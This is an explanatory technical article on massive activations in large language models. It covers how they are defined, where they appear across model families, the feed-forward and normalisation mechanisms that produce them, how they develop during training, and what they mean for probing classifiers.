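# What massive activations in language models encode, and how to keep token position from misleading probes

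## What are massive activations, and what is a probe?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Most of the numbers are small, but at a few tokens, a few of them are thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these massive activations.

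A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the text from one of these lists, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object of its verb. Researchers train probes to find out what a language model represents, and at which layer. The probe's input includes the extreme entries, so anyone interpreting its score has reason to ask what those entries encode.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

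Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token's starting vector, called its embedding, in a table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 Meta model and the usual example in this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. Each numbered coordinate is a dimension, so dimension 1415 is the same coordinate in every token's vector. Some papers call a dimension a channel, feature or neuron.

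A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each one computes a vector and adds it to what is already there, so that for a whole layer

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer's two blocks contribute. Written out from the start, the hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of all contributions so far. If one layer adds 2,000 to some dimension, the 2,000 stays there until another layer subtracts it.

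The blocks do not work on the hidden state at its raw size. Before each block, most recent models apply a rescaling step called RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. In the form that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give, it turns entry $x_i$ of a hidden state with $d$ dimensions into

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}.$$

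Here $g_i$ is a weight that the model learns for dimension $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Without the weights, every output would have the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B. The model normalises only the copy that goes into the block and leaves the running sum unchanged, so the running sum can still hold enormous numbers despite the many normalisation steps.

### How large is massive?

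Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations and gave the first systematic account of them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least or around 1,000 times the median magnitude at its layer, though they call this definition loose. They also surveyed many models and ran experiments on what the values do. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace earlier, isolated reports back to Timkey and van Schijndel, who in 2021 found dimensions of GPT-2 with extremely large values.

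In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest entries they found at a middle layer had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. The largest is about 13,000 times the median, and these four are the only massive activations among some 40,000 entries for a short sentence. The fifth-largest entry, 157, passes the first test but falls a little short of the second, at roughly 785 times the median, which shows why the definition has to be loose. The gap is clearer in LLaMA2-13B, where the two massive activations measure 1,264 and 781 and the next-largest entry is 51.

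RMSNorm shrinks all but the largest entries of a vector like this to nearly zero. Take a token with one entry of 2,622, one of 1,547, and 4,094 entries of about 0.2. Its root mean square is about 47.6. Dividing by that turns the two large entries into 55.1 and 32.5 and the rest into about 0.004. At an ordinary token, where every entry is near 0.2, the same step produces entries near 1. The two large values therefore account for almost all of the normalised vector's length of 64, and the next block receives almost nothing from the other 4,094 dimensions. Sun and colleagues saw this pattern in the real model, where tokens with massive activations looked like vectors with two non-zero elements after normalisation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, calls such a token a spike token.

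Later studies applied the criterion to newer models, and it mostly held up. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations in models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 releases, but none in one version of OLMo 2 when the input began with the special start token. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from eight families, including Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, and counted 20 that met the criterion. (The count may be slightly too high, because the paper's figures give peak-to-median ratios of only about 59 for Gemma 2 2B and 742 for Qwen3.5-27B, both of which it counts.) The newest study, by Mao and colleagues, covers six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and traces the massive values to a single early feed-forward block.

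In the failures that Chen and colleagues report, each half of the criterion excludes some models. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 7,968, three times the LLaMA2-7B peak, but the median entry at that token is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 574. Three Qwen3.5 models fail for the opposite reason, because their activations are small overall. The largest in the 9B model is 956.

Such counts are not always comparable, because papers take the median over different sets of values. Sun and colleagues take it over all tokens and dimensions at a layer, which they call the "hidden state". Chen and colleagues take it over only the entries of the token where the peak occurs. If that token's ordinary entries are larger than those of its neighbours, the second method gives a lower ratio of peak to median, and a borderline model can pass the first test and fail the second.

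### Outlier features and outlier dimensions

Papers often conflate massive activations with outlier features and outlier dimensions. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described outlier features in *LLM.int8()*, having found them while trying to store model values in 8 bits. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied outlier dimensions in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had already used that name in *BERT Busters* for something they measured quite differently. The definitions differ in what is counted, how large it must be and how often it must occur.

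| Term | Work | What it picks out | Size threshold | How widespread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | Sun and colleagues | One entry, at one token and one dimension | Above 100, and around 1,000 or more times the median | No threshold; in practice a few tokens and a few dimensions |
| Outlier feature | Dettmers and colleagues | A whole dimension | Magnitude of at least 6.0 | At least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions |
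| Outlier dimension | Macocco and colleagues | A whole dimension of the last layer | Within the top 1% of absolute values in that layer | At least 50% of inputs |
| Outlier dimension | Kovaleva and colleagues | A dimension of the model's normalisation weights | Scaling factor and bias both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean | At least half of the layers |

Dettmers and colleagues chose the thresholds for outlier features for practical engineering reasons. They found that 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy when every dimension with values of 6.0 or more was processed separately at higher precision. They chose the 25% and 6% figures so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature. The 6.0 is an absolute magnitude, although Chen and colleagues describe it as six standard deviations. In models with 6.7 billion or more parameters, outlier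 features appeared in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. One 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token sequence, all within six dimensions.

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations are just the largest values of these outlier features. They applied the outlier-feature thresholds to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, counting a dimension only if it met them on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these was a dimension with massive activations.

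That result follows partly from the 6% threshold. The test sequences were 4,096 tokens long, so a dimension needed large values at about 246 tokens to count as an outlier feature, but LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at two tokens at most. Massive activations alone could therefore never qualify a dimension. The result also shows that the same dimensions are unremarkable at the other tokens, since otherwise some of them would have met the threshold. The check covers two models from one family, so it does not rule out an overlap in other models.

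Macocco and colleagues use "outlier dimensions" to mean dimensions whose values are large for most tokens. They ran eight models on 50,000 text fragments, ranked all last-layer values by magnitude, and kept each dimension whose median value fell in the top 1%. This left 4 to 38 of the several thousand dimensions in each model. Their threshold is relative, so an outlier dimension's values can be far below 100. They also looked for massive activations in the last layer of the same models and found none.

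Smaller and older models have such dimensions too. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) reports that in BERT, a 2018 model that reads a sentence in both directions at once, dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of all hidden states. Kovaleva and colleagues used the normalisation weights and identified dimensions 308 and 381 in a model of the same name and size. They note that copies of BERT from different repositories have their outliers in different dimensions, which may explain some of the mismatch. The difference in method may explain the rest.

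The terminology doesn't show which phenomenon a paper is describing. For example, *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "activation outliers" for extreme layer outputs in LLaMA2-7B, which Macocco and colleagues treat as equivalent to massive activations. The safest way to tell is to count how many tokens show the large value.

### What a probe measures

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic procedure. Researchers run a trained language model on some text, record its hidden states at one layer, and label each one, using a linguist's annotations or some other source. They then train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state, leaving the language model unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. The simplest probes use only a weighted sum of the hidden state's dimensions, while others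 combine them in more complicated ways. The method is still widely used. For example, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports truth probes on dozens of models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

In the sentence "The chef chopped the onion", the hidden state of "chef" at, for example, layer 6 gets the label "subject", and that of "onion" gets "object". Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, built such a probe for BERT and GPT-2. They trained a separate classifier for each layer on 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns. Since the two labels are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

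If the probe scores 90%, the hidden states differ between subjects and objects in some way that this classifier can detect, but the difference need not be grammatical. Chefs usually chop and onions usually get chopped, so a probe can do well from the meaning of the noun alone. Papadimitriou and colleagues found high accuracy for nouns in typical roles even at layer 0, before the model has combined any words. For nouns in unusual roles, as in "The onion chopped the chef", the probes became accurate only in the higher layers. Because typical nouns dominate any ordinary corpus, the average score was high at every layer and did not show where the model's representation of grammatical role emerges.

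Belinkov lists further reasons for caution. An accuracy such as 87.8% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or that of the same probe on a model with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. A flexible probe may also have memorised which words go with which label, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the language model. Even a well-controlled success is a correlation, which shows that the information is available in the hidden state but not whether the language model uses it to predict anything. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the information may be missing or may be in a form that the probe cannot extract.

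A probe can also pick up token position instead of grammar. English distinguishes subjects from objects largely by word order, as *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions (2023)* points out, so a noun near the start of a sentence is more likely to be a subject. A probe that reads only position can therefore score well above chance. Position is also easy to read. Luo and colleagues used a linear probe to recover it almost perfectly from the lowest three layers of BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

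## Where do massive activations appear, and what produces them?

In each model, massive activations appear in the same few dimensions whatever the text, but the tokens where they appear differ between models. Sun and colleagues showed this in 2024 by running models on long texts and recording the hidden states after every layer, and they sorted the models into three groups.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
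|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters (tokens that separate stretches of text, such as periods, commas and newlines), and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Two occur at the first token, and two more occur at the first period or newline if the text has one. Later periods have none, so these values cannot mark sentence ends in general. LLaMA2-13B uses dimensions 2100 and 4743, and Mixtral-8x7B uses 2070 and 3398. In Mixtral, the affected tokens are mostly early in a long input.

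Where massive activations appear also depends on whether the input begins with the model's special start token. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) gave Mistral-7B a text without one and found massive activations at the first period but not at the first word. When they put the start token in front, it had massive activations and the period lost its own. When they inserted it after the period instead, both tokens had them. In LLaMA-2 models, the first position triggers massive activations, and the start token itself does not. Two studies of the same model can therefore report massive activations at different tokens because only one prepends a start token.

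### From the early layers to the late ones

Sun, Canziani and colleagues followed massive activations through Llama and Qwen models block by block. In LLaMA2-7B, spike tokens have entries of ordinary size until the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the extreme values in a single step. The feed-forward block of layer 31 adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which brings the sum back to the normal range. This agrees with the 2024 study, in which the massive activations stayed nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30.

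The layers in between typically change these dimensions by amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations, so a block might change an entry of 2,000 by only 2 to 20. The running sum preserves the value without any further mechanism.

Other models use more blocks to inject or cancel the values. Qwen2.5-7B injects them in layers 4 and 5, and Qwen2.5-14B uses four late blocks to cancel them. Without cancellation, the final normalisation step would shrink all the other dimensions of a spike token to almost nothing just before the model predicts the next token. Shi and colleagues report that in Qwen3-4B, the first token has massive activations again in the last two layers, after the cancellation, but they don't explain why.

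### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

How can one block turn ordinary numbers into thousands? The feed-forward block in these models multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. Write $x$ for the normalised hidden state of one token. The block computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

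where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and suppresses large negative ones: it turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $c_{ki}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects intermediate unit $i$ to output dimension $k$. Then

$$F(x)_k = \sum_i c_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_i^\top x)\,(b_i^\top x).$$

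Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and compared the gate vector before and after SiLU. For spike tokens, its direction and length hardly changed. They therefore replaced $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$, which gives

$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top U_k x, \qquad U_k=\sum_i c_{ki}\,a_i b_i^\top.$$

Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so the output is a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_j \lambda_j (s_j^\top x)^2$. In most dimensions no eigenvalue stands out. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue far exceeds the rest, and its term alone nearly determines the output:

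$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda\,(s^\top x)^2 = \lambda\, d\,\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so that $s^\top x=\sqrt d\cos\theta$. (The final line printed in the paper is $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which must be a slip, because the line before it has the square.)

In LLaMA2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, an input that points exactly along $s$ produces $4{,}096\,\lambda$, whereas the misprinted formula would give only $64\,\lambda$. The output falls to $1{,}024\,\lambda$ when the cosine between the input and $s$ is 0.5, and to about $41\,\lambda$ when it is 0.1. For an input in a random direction, the squared cosine averages $1/d$, so the output averages $\lambda$. Most tokens are nearly perpendicular to $s$, so they get no unusual boost.

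The weights also explain why the same few dimensions spike together. For these dimensions, $W_{\text{down}}$ has abnormally large entries at certain intermediate units, whose rows $a_i$ and $b_i$ are almost parallel. If one such unit dominates, $s$ is the common direction of $a_i$ and $b_i$, and $\lambda$ is $c_{ki}$ times the product of their lengths. Only $c_{ki}$ depends on the output dimension, so every spike dimension responds to the same direction $s$, and the ratios between their values stay fixed.

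The magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B fit this. If the two larger values belong to one token and the two smaller to the other, the ratio between a token's two values is nearly the same for both tokens (2,622 / 1,547 = 1.69 and 802 / 477 = 1.68). The output depends on the square of the token's cosine with $s$, and 802 is 31% of 2,622, so the formula also implies that the second token's cosine is about 0.55 times the first's.

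### Massive weights

Oh and colleagues had already tested how much depends on those few rows. They fed the start token to a model, found the early layer where extreme values first appear among the intermediate units, and picked the $k$ units with the largest values. They call the corresponding rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ massive weights. In Llama 3 8B, the top five units account for 40,960 weights, about 0.0005% of the model.

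Setting these five rows to zero raised the model's average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.2 to 122.7, and mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. Zeroing every row of the two matrices except those five removed thousands of times more weights, but accuracy fell only to 71.0% and perplexity rose to about 21. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row brought accuracy nearly back to normal. This strongly supports the idea that one unit dominates, but models of 70 billion parameters or more needed the top 30 rows.

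Each layer of Mixtral-8x7B has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that picks two of them for each token. In layer 2, the router assigns nearly all of its probability for the start token to one expert, and that expert contains the massive weights.

### Does the approximation hold in other models?

Mao and colleagues dispute the step that replaces SiLU with the identity, an approximation that roughly holds in only one of the six models they examined. They also object that the derivation leaves out what is special about the input, and they trace the effect to a single input dimension.

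In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a large value in dimension 894 of the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward block of layer 2 appears to cause the massive activations. The model was given sequences of five random tokens with no start token. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and values below 2 in absolute value in all other dimensions, while the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894. To test whether this dimension causes the spike, the block was given artificial random vectors whose largest entry had been swapped into a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared in the output when the entry was moved to dimension 894, but not when it was moved to dimension 0 or 1742.

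They also derived that, as the value $v$ in that dimension grows, the output approaches $v^2$ times a fixed vector, which is a mixture of columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. A column contributes only if its unit's gate weight for the dimension is positive, because SiLU suppresses the others. For dimension 894, one column accounts for 99.98% of the squared weight in the mixture, and that column already has a few huge entries, like a massive activation.

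The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. In both, the output grows with the square of one number, and one intermediate unit produces nearly all of it. SiLU only has to act as the identity for that unit, which it does whenever the unit's input is large and positive. Its effect on the thousands of other units hardly matters. The version by Mao and colleagues also handles the sign of the input correctly. The $\cos^2\theta$ formula gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, but in the real block, reversing the input makes the gate negative, and SiLU brings it close to zero.

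### The onset layer and the part RMSNorm plays

Shi and colleagues likewise locate the onset in one layer, but they attribute it partly to RMSNorm. In Qwen3-4B, the first token looks like the others until layer 7. There, the RMSNorm step before the feed-forward block produces a much longer vector for the first token than for the rest, and the block then amplifies it further. This happens because the first token's hidden state at that layer is concentrated in dimensions where RMSNorm's learned weights are large.

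This is consistent with the quadratic formula. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold RMSNorm's learned weights into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, which is mathematically equivalent, so the effect is part of $s$ and $\lambda$ and doesn't appear as a separate step.

Shi and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Without the RMSNorm step, the massive activations were still there but much smaller. Without the feed-forward block of layer 7, the first token still developed elevated values in the middle layers, though these faded in deeper ones. Other blocks can evidently produce a weaker version of the massive activations, which partly conflicts with the claim that a single layer fully explains them.

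The studies mostly agree on where the onset lies when they cover the same model.

| Model | Layers | Onset | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Sun and colleagues (2024); Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Sun and colleagues (2024); Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 2 | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | Layer 4 | Oh and colleagues |
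| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | Layer 6 | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Layer 6 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layer 4 | Shi and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues add layer 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Shi and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues |

In all of these models, massive activations first appear within the first fifth of the layers. The onsets in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are four layers apart, even though the models are closely related. The gap may reflect a real difference between the releases or a difference in method. Oh and colleagues always fed the model its start token, while Shi and colleagues looked for the layer with the sharpest jump.

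### Why the first token?

A token spikes if its vector points along $s$ when it reaches the right block, so the remaining question is why the first token's vector does. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has nothing before it and gives itself all of its attention. The attention block normally mixes information from many tokens in proportions that depend on the text. For the first token it reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix,

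$$\text{Attention}(x^{(1)}) = \sum_h W_O^{(h)\top} W_V^{(h)\top} x^{(1)},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, the parallel units of an attention block, and $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ are the head's learned value and output matrices. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed map steers the first token towards $s$, whatever the token is.

They tested the claim by placing every token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. This test is exhaustive for that position because the first token's hidden state at every layer depends only on which token it is. The share of tokens that spiked was 98.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, about 99.7% in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, 99.8% in Llama 3 8B, and 99.9% in Qwen3-8B and 14B. In LLaMA2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens failed to spike. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions.

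The fixed matrix can only be part of the explanation, because a linear map sends different inputs to different outputs. Nearly all embeddings must therefore already share some component that the early layers can turn towards $s$. The exceptions fit this explanation because they are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings have barely moved from their random starting values.

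On this account, delimiters spike because the model processes them much like the first token. The embeddings of periods and newlines are nearly parallel to the vector of learned RMSNorm weights, so they have unusually large norms after normalisation. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, regardless of what came before. Because they take in little from their context, they go through nearly the same fixed map as the first token and also end up near $s$.

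This explains why a period can spike but not why only the first one does in LLaMA2-7B, since later periods have the same embedding. One possible reason comes from the Mistral-7B experiment, where an earlier start token was enough to stop the period from spiking, perhaps because the period then attended more to the start token and less to itself. But in LLaMA2-7B the first token and the first period both spike in the same sequence, so an earlier spike does not always prevent a later one.

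Sun and colleagues suggested in 2024 why training might favour these tokens. Every later token can attend to the first one, so it is a convenient place to store a constant that the whole sequence needs. Periods and words like "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. The delay of a few layers would let the model first pass on whatever meaning the token did have. The paper did not test these guesses about purpose, which are compatible with any of the mechanisms above.

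### A different route in GPT-2

GPT-2 can single out the first token without self-attention. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, whereas LLaMA models encode position only inside the attention computation. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, passed the vector for the first position through the first layer's feed-forward block and added the original vector to the output. In the result, the values at dimensions 138, 378 and 447 were each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

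They then intervened in the 124-million-parameter model on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code, and measured the share of attention that tokens in the second half of a text give to the first token. Without intervention, the share is 56%, which makes the first token an attention sink, a token that draws much of the attention of many heads whatever its meaning. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut the share to 1.7%. Zeroing the first token's embedding, which removes the word itself, left the share at 56%.

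Position alone therefore drives the effect in GPT-2. The interventions measure attention, not activation size, so they give only indirect evidence about massive activations. However, zeroing the key weights for the three extreme dimensions also weakened the sink, to 37%, while zeroing those for three random dimensions had no effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not expect the same circuit in other models, because each of its parts is missing from at least one other model that still has attention sinks.

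A model also doesn't need a quadratic amplifier to produce massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the gated block described above, 3,369 with an older two-layer design, 688 with a single linear layer, and 637 with extra attention blocks in place of the feed-forward blocks. The last two designs build up large values gradually over many layers, while the first two do so in one step.

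### Newer and hybrid models

How the largest activation changes across layers varies far more among recent open models than it did in the LLaMA-2 generation. Chen and colleagues recorded the largest activation at every layer of their 24 models and saw two broad patterns. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, it jumps in an early or middle layer and stays high, much as in LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more smoothly and often reaches its maximum late. They offer these patterns as a description of the curves, not a strict classification. The curves also don't follow a single token or dimension through the layers, so a late maximum may belong to a different token or dimension from an early spike.

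The sizes of massive activations differ even more. The peak is 696,320 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, but only in the hundreds or low thousands in Qwen3.5 models. Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks. Mixture-of-experts models have lower peaks than dense models. The peak is 1,512 in the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B and 35,328 in the dense Qwen3-32B, and the equivalent Qwen3.5 pair differs by a factor of 14. These are only two pairs, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

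Some of the newest models use full attention only at intervals and linear attention in most layers. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at each token. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that where extreme values appear in these hybrids depends on where the full-attention layers are. They tracked the token that receives the most attention in each text. In models with one full-attention layer in twelve, that token's largest activation peaked immediately before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, across five kinds of linear attention and two model sizes.

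Massive activations shrink less between peaks when the peaks are closer together. In 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet models, activations in the layers between two peaks averaged 18% of the peak value when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% when one in six did, and 78% when one in three did. When every layer uses full attention, as in an ordinary transformer, the peaks merge into one long plateau. The same pattern of peaks and plateaus appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families.

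To test whether the full-attention layer determines where massive activations peak, Su and colleagues trained small models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late. The peak moved with the layer. This is better evidence than the survey of finished models because only the layer's position changed between runs. The result also means that the pattern of early layers injecting massive activations and late layers cancelling them describes ordinary transformers, not language models in general.

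The output gates in Qwen3.5's full-attention layers may also help explain its low peaks. These gates scale attention's output up or down depending on the current hidden state. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added such gates to their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to about 200, and perplexity barely changed. Su and colleagues also saw a strong reduction in their hybrid models, although small peaks remained in the same places.

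### When they emerge in training

Massive activations are absent from an untrained model. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* using Pythia, a suite of nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 published snapshots from training. For every layer, they computed the ratio of the largest activation to the median, averaged over 10 texts. By the end of training, this ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. The smallest model never meets the usual definition of massive activations, so they relaxed the definition and tracked the largest activation whatever its size.

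In the middle layers the ratio rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and it is still rising when training ends. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaks within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then declines. A single formula fits both shapes:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step and the other five letters are constants fitted separately to each layer ($\lambda$ here is a rate of decay, not an eigenvalue). On average it accounts for 98.4% of the variation. With five free constants per layer and such smooth curves, a close fit is not very surprising, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theory for why the curve takes this form. A falling ratio also need not mean a shrinking activation, since the median may have grown.

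Massive activations can appear very early in training. In one of the small hybrids that Su and colleagues trained, the peak was visible after a billion tokens. How the activations change after that seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation in Ling-mini grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, doubling the training from 100 to 200 billion tokens reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848.

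Training settings affect the size of massive activations at least as much as training duration does. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, raised the peak in that model to 12,275. Excluding the first 1,024 positions of each text from the training objective raised it to 38,470, with no change in perplexity. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts text.

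## Do massive activations carry information about the text?

Massive activations mostly do not carry information about the text. In the most closely studied models, their values are nearly the same whatever the text, and replacing them with fixed numbers leaves performance intact. But the text partly determines which tokens have them, so their location can carry a little information.

Sun and colleagues measured how much massive activations vary over 100 sequences. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. In both cases the standard deviation is about 5.5% of the average's magnitude, compared with about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. An activation of median size in the 7B model averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the average itself.

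A variation of 5.5% is still large in absolute terms when the value itself is huge. The standard deviation of 141 is several hundred times that of an ordinary entry, and a model could in principle use that variation. Sun and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the values and measuring the effect.

### Zeroing the values and fixing them at their means

They intervened once per run, on the hidden state where the massive activations first appear, and then let the model run as normal. In one condition they set the massive activations to zero, and in another to their averages over the 100 sequences.

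| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations reduced the 7B model's accuracy on these tasks to about 40%, roughly what random guessing would score. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

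The collapse shows that the later layers depend on a large value there, but not that the value carries information about the text. Similarly, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 32. Changing the 32 to zero makes every answer wrong, even though the 32 contains no information about the temperature being converted. Mean replacement is a better test for information because it removes the variation between texts and keeps everything else. It lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and raised perplexity on two other text collections by only 0.01 and 0.02.

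Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work like bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add at each layer. They found the same contrast in CLIP, an image model. The language-model evidence comes from two models in one family, and average scores could hide an effect on a few unusual texts. The intervention also left the massive activations at their original tokens, so it tested whether their size matters, but not their location.

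### What later blocks receive

A deviation of 141 matters so little because RMSNorm divides every entry by the vector's root mean square, which at a spike token depends almost entirely on the massive entries. The table shows the result for four LLaMA2-7B tokens, with all ordinary entries set to 0.2. The table omits RMSNorm's learned weights, which multiply a given dimension by the same factor at every token.

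| Token | Massive entries | Root mean square | Massive entries after RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, average values | 2,557 and −1,507 | 46.4 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 |
| First token, both values one standard deviation larger | 2,698 and −1,590 | 48.9 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 |
| First period | 802 and −477 | 14.6 | 55.0 and −32.7 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary token | None | 0.2 | None | 1 |

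(The row for the period uses the two smaller values from the sample sentence in the 2024 study, on the assumption that both belong to the period and have the same signs as the first token's.)

The period's massive entries are less than a third the size of the first token's, but the normalised vectors are almost identical. RMSNorm removes a vector's overall size and keeps only the ratios between its entries, and the feed-forward block that creates massive activations gives them a nearly fixed ratio. The standard deviations of the two massive values, 141 and 83, have the same ratio as their means, 1.70, as one would expect if the values rise and fall together. Even if only the larger value rose by one standard deviation, the normalised pair would still be 55.9 and −31.2.

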